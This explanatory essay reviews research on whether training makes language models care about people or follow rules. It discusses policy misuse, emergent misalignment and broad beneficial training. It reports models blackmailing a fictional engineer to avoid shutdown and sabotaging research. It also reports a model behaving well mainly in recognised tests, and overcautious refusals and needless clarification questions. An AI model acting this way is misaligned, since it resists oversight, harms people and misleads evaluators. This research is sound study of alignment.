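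One specification explained how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement. With this specification, training on documents and then on conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough of those conversations, fine-tuning alone did as well in Qwen3-32B, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of conversations needed. When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-32B and replaced 2% of the good answers with bad ones, the rate rose from 6% to 31%. It was 65% without the documents, so they gave partial protection in this case.

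The researchers then compared three specifications with the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind each one, and the third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. Both additions lowered the rate of harmful actions and reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. For example, an assistant might use a rule about Ruth's privacy as its reason for not calling an ambulance.

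| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The reasons worked better than the subrules, especially in Qwen2.5-32B. A model that connects a rule to its purpose is less able to use the rule against that purpose, as someone who favours care would predict. But the subrules helped too, so a defender of rules can say that the first specification just had too few of them. Neither side can claim the result outright, because the specification with reasons still contained all five rules. The comparison didn't include a model trained on concern for people's welfare without any rules. The closest test of that is still the one by Kundu and colleagues, which used a single principle about humanity's good.

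The experiment also can't rule out a proxy motive. A model that wanted to look principled would have good reason to avoid obvious excuses. It would have less reason to avoid the harm itself if it thought nobody was checking, and the test didn't separate those cases.

### Actions and the reasoning behind them

Anthropic has run similar experiments on its own models. In an earlier test, its model Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when given the chance.

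The researchers began with about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. They then generated new answers to the same kind of situation, with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values. They removed these instructions before training the model on the answers. In another set of examples, a user faced the ethical dilemma instead, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice.

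| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Rate of serious wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users in a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Training on examples that included ethical reasoning removed most of the bad conduct, while training on examples of the right action alone removed less than a third of it. Conversations in which the assistant gave advice worked as well as 28 times as much data about temptation, even though the assistant never had to resist anything itself in those conversations. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles, the rate of bad conduct went back up to 19%.

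This looks like good evidence that models learn something more general than a list of actions, but it may not be care. The extra instructions that worked best were to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, keep to established norms and leave final decisions to people, and they didn't mention anybody's welfare. Someone who conscientiously obeys rules and can explain why they matter would give the same answers. The two sets of examples about temptation also differed in more than their reasoning, because the researchers had generated new answers.

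A model can also learn a narrow lesson. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on artificial temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that learned from broader material. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently learned how to behave in that sort of test. This result could support either the view that a model follows rules or the view that it has proxy motives, and it is a reason not to treat a low rate of misbehavior on one test as a sign of good character.

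Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about admirable AI systems. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. A model can therefore learn a lot about a good character without fully adopting it.

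Other developers have found the same gap between knowing and doing. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that early versions of a trained Gemini model could state the desired traits but didn't reliably act on them. In another attempt, a model was trained to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Every example was sensible, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when somebody asked what 1 + 1 was. It had learned to ask questions without learning the reason for asking. An assistant trained on hundreds of conversations with grieving people could similarly start offering condolences to everyone.

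The effects of such documents may also fade if later training doesn't reinforce them, even when the values they teach are easy to learn. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on documents about systems that behave badly. After further reasoning training, mostly on mathematics and code, the two models behaved about equally well in realistic tests. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage of training on documents about animals' interests had disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The later training in Anthropic's experiment aimed at harmlessness, so it may have kept reinforcing what the documents taught.

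### Narrow training and general character

Some evidence that models learn general traits comes from training them to do something bad. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code could then behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ten quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank.

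The researchers looked for a cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate patterns that people can often interpret. One pattern became much more active after training on incorrect answers. In ordinary text, it was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. OpenAI calls it a "misaligned persona". When the researchers strengthened the pattern in the original model, the model misbehaved. Weakening it in the misbehaving models improved their behavior, though less completely in a model trained on bad legal information than in one trained on insecure code. Further training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to bring the insecure-code model's misalignment score down to zero.

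Simplicity is one possible explanation for why a model trained to give bad advice on one subject also behaves badly on others. To give bad advice only about cars, a model has to learn both the bad conduct and where it stops. If it already has the concept of a careless or malicious character, it may learn to play that character everywhere more easily than only when discussing cars. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how fast models learned at different stages, looking for a run that learned the narrow task without behaving worse elsewhere. None of the runs that learned the task equally well had clearly better general conduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) rules out the alternative that the training only weakens earlier safety training, because a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned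 as the ordinary one.

Some researchers doubt that a change of character is the right description. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that, in all twelve settings tested, a question was less likely to get a bad answer if the model's internal representation of it lay further from the training examples. That looks more like ordinary generalisation, in which similar questions get similar answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows that superficial features of the data can mislead researchers. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread so far.

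The persona result is still the closest anyone has come to the test suggested earlier, of whether a single change inside Ruth's assistant would alter all its conduct towards her. Changing one pattern in GPT-4o altered its conduct across many subjects, which supports the view that a single internal state can guide varied conduct, as a caring motive would have to. But the pattern represents a kind of character, not an estimate of how well someone's life is going, and a good character could be one that cares, follows rules or likes praise.

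Ease of learning favours bad traits as much as good ones. If training on a small set of bad answers can make a model act like a villain, then kindness isn't the likely result of training just because it is a broad and familiar trait. The result depends on which trait the training examples fit. Someone worried about proxy motives can add that human writing is also full of flatterers, so a model rewarded for flattery has a familiar character to imitate.

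### Good conduct also spreads

The main evidence in the good direction comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with difficult conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's long-term welfare. On 44 of 53 separate tests of good conduct, this model did better than one given only the ordinary training.

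In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests for deception and for cheating on coding tasks, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. It is hard to see how separate rules about medical conversations could stop a model from cheating at programming. This is probably the best evidence so far that a model can learn a general disposition to behave well from examples in one area.

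In a control experiment, the researchers used conversations from many areas but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the beneficial traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven. So a wish to be useful to the user doesn't explain the gains. But the gains could still come from another proxy motive, a wish to satisfy whoever grades ethical conduct, because the graders rewarded the same answers that a well-meaning model would give.

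Part of the gain may also have come from caution, since the model refused 23.9% of test requests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, their model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests that used real conversations, though by a smaller average margin of 3.6 points. Some of the improvement therefore carries over to ordinary use, even if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

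The same researchers tested whether good conduct has a single source by comparing scores on many tests across a range of OpenAI's models. If one motive controlled everything, a model that did well on one test should usually do well on the others. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107. The strongest common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. So the models seem to share some general tendency to behave well, but much of their good conduct is specific to the kind of test.

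Even a general tendency need not be a caring one. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. They wrote one set of principles that judged actions by their consequences, one by duties, one by virtues, and a fourth that told the model to serve and obey people. For each set, they trained models on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good answers to a single kind of bad request, such as help with harassment. All of these models, including those trained to obey, gave harmful answers to other kinds of request less often, by at least about 56 percentage points.

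The researchers then asked the models whether they agreed with various moral statements. Models trained on the consequentialist answers tended to agree with statements about outcomes, while those trained on the duty-based answers tended to agree with statements about following moral rules whatever the consequences. The results were less clear for the models trained to obey. Although the training answers mostly declined to help with harassment or crime, the models picked up the outlook behind them.

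This makes broad generalisation weaker evidence for care. A model can apparently acquire the general character of someone devoted to rules about as easily as that of someone devoted to good outcomes. It would then behave well in new kinds of situation, as a defender of care predicts, but out of concern for rules. Agreeing with a statement is weak evidence of a motive, and this model was far smaller than current assistants. Still, the experiment shows that whether a model's motive is general is a separate question from whether that motive is care or concern for rules.

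### What developers have chosen

Developers have to choose between values and rules before these questions are settled. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have, mostly favours good values and judgement over strict rules. As Li and colleagues explain, one reason is the hypothesis that a model which understands why a rule exists can work out what to do when no rule applies. The rival hypothesis is that detailed rules cover more cases, while values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar ones.

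The constitution also gives the reason that a narrow rule could teach a model a bad general motive, which resembles emergent misalignment. For example, a model might learn to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional problem, even when this won't help the person. Anthropic worries that the model might conclude that it is the kind of thing that protects itself instead of meeting people's needs, and then act that way elsewhere. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to argue around, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases.

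OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's specification around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed advice on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Care is one of the five values, but the foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, within limits that OpenAI sets. A model that learned these values perfectly would sometimes do what Ruth wanted even when a model that cared only about her welfare would do something else.

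A specification describes the model a developer wants, but training may produce a slightly different one. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests that models will most easily learn values that come up often in training and match concepts they already have. Care for other people could meet both conditions. But the essay also describes a model that learns most of the values in its specification along with some unprincipled exceptions that earn a lot of reward. For example, an assistant might be honest with a user about her health and money but flatter her about her poetry, because the people who trained it rewarded praise for their own poems.
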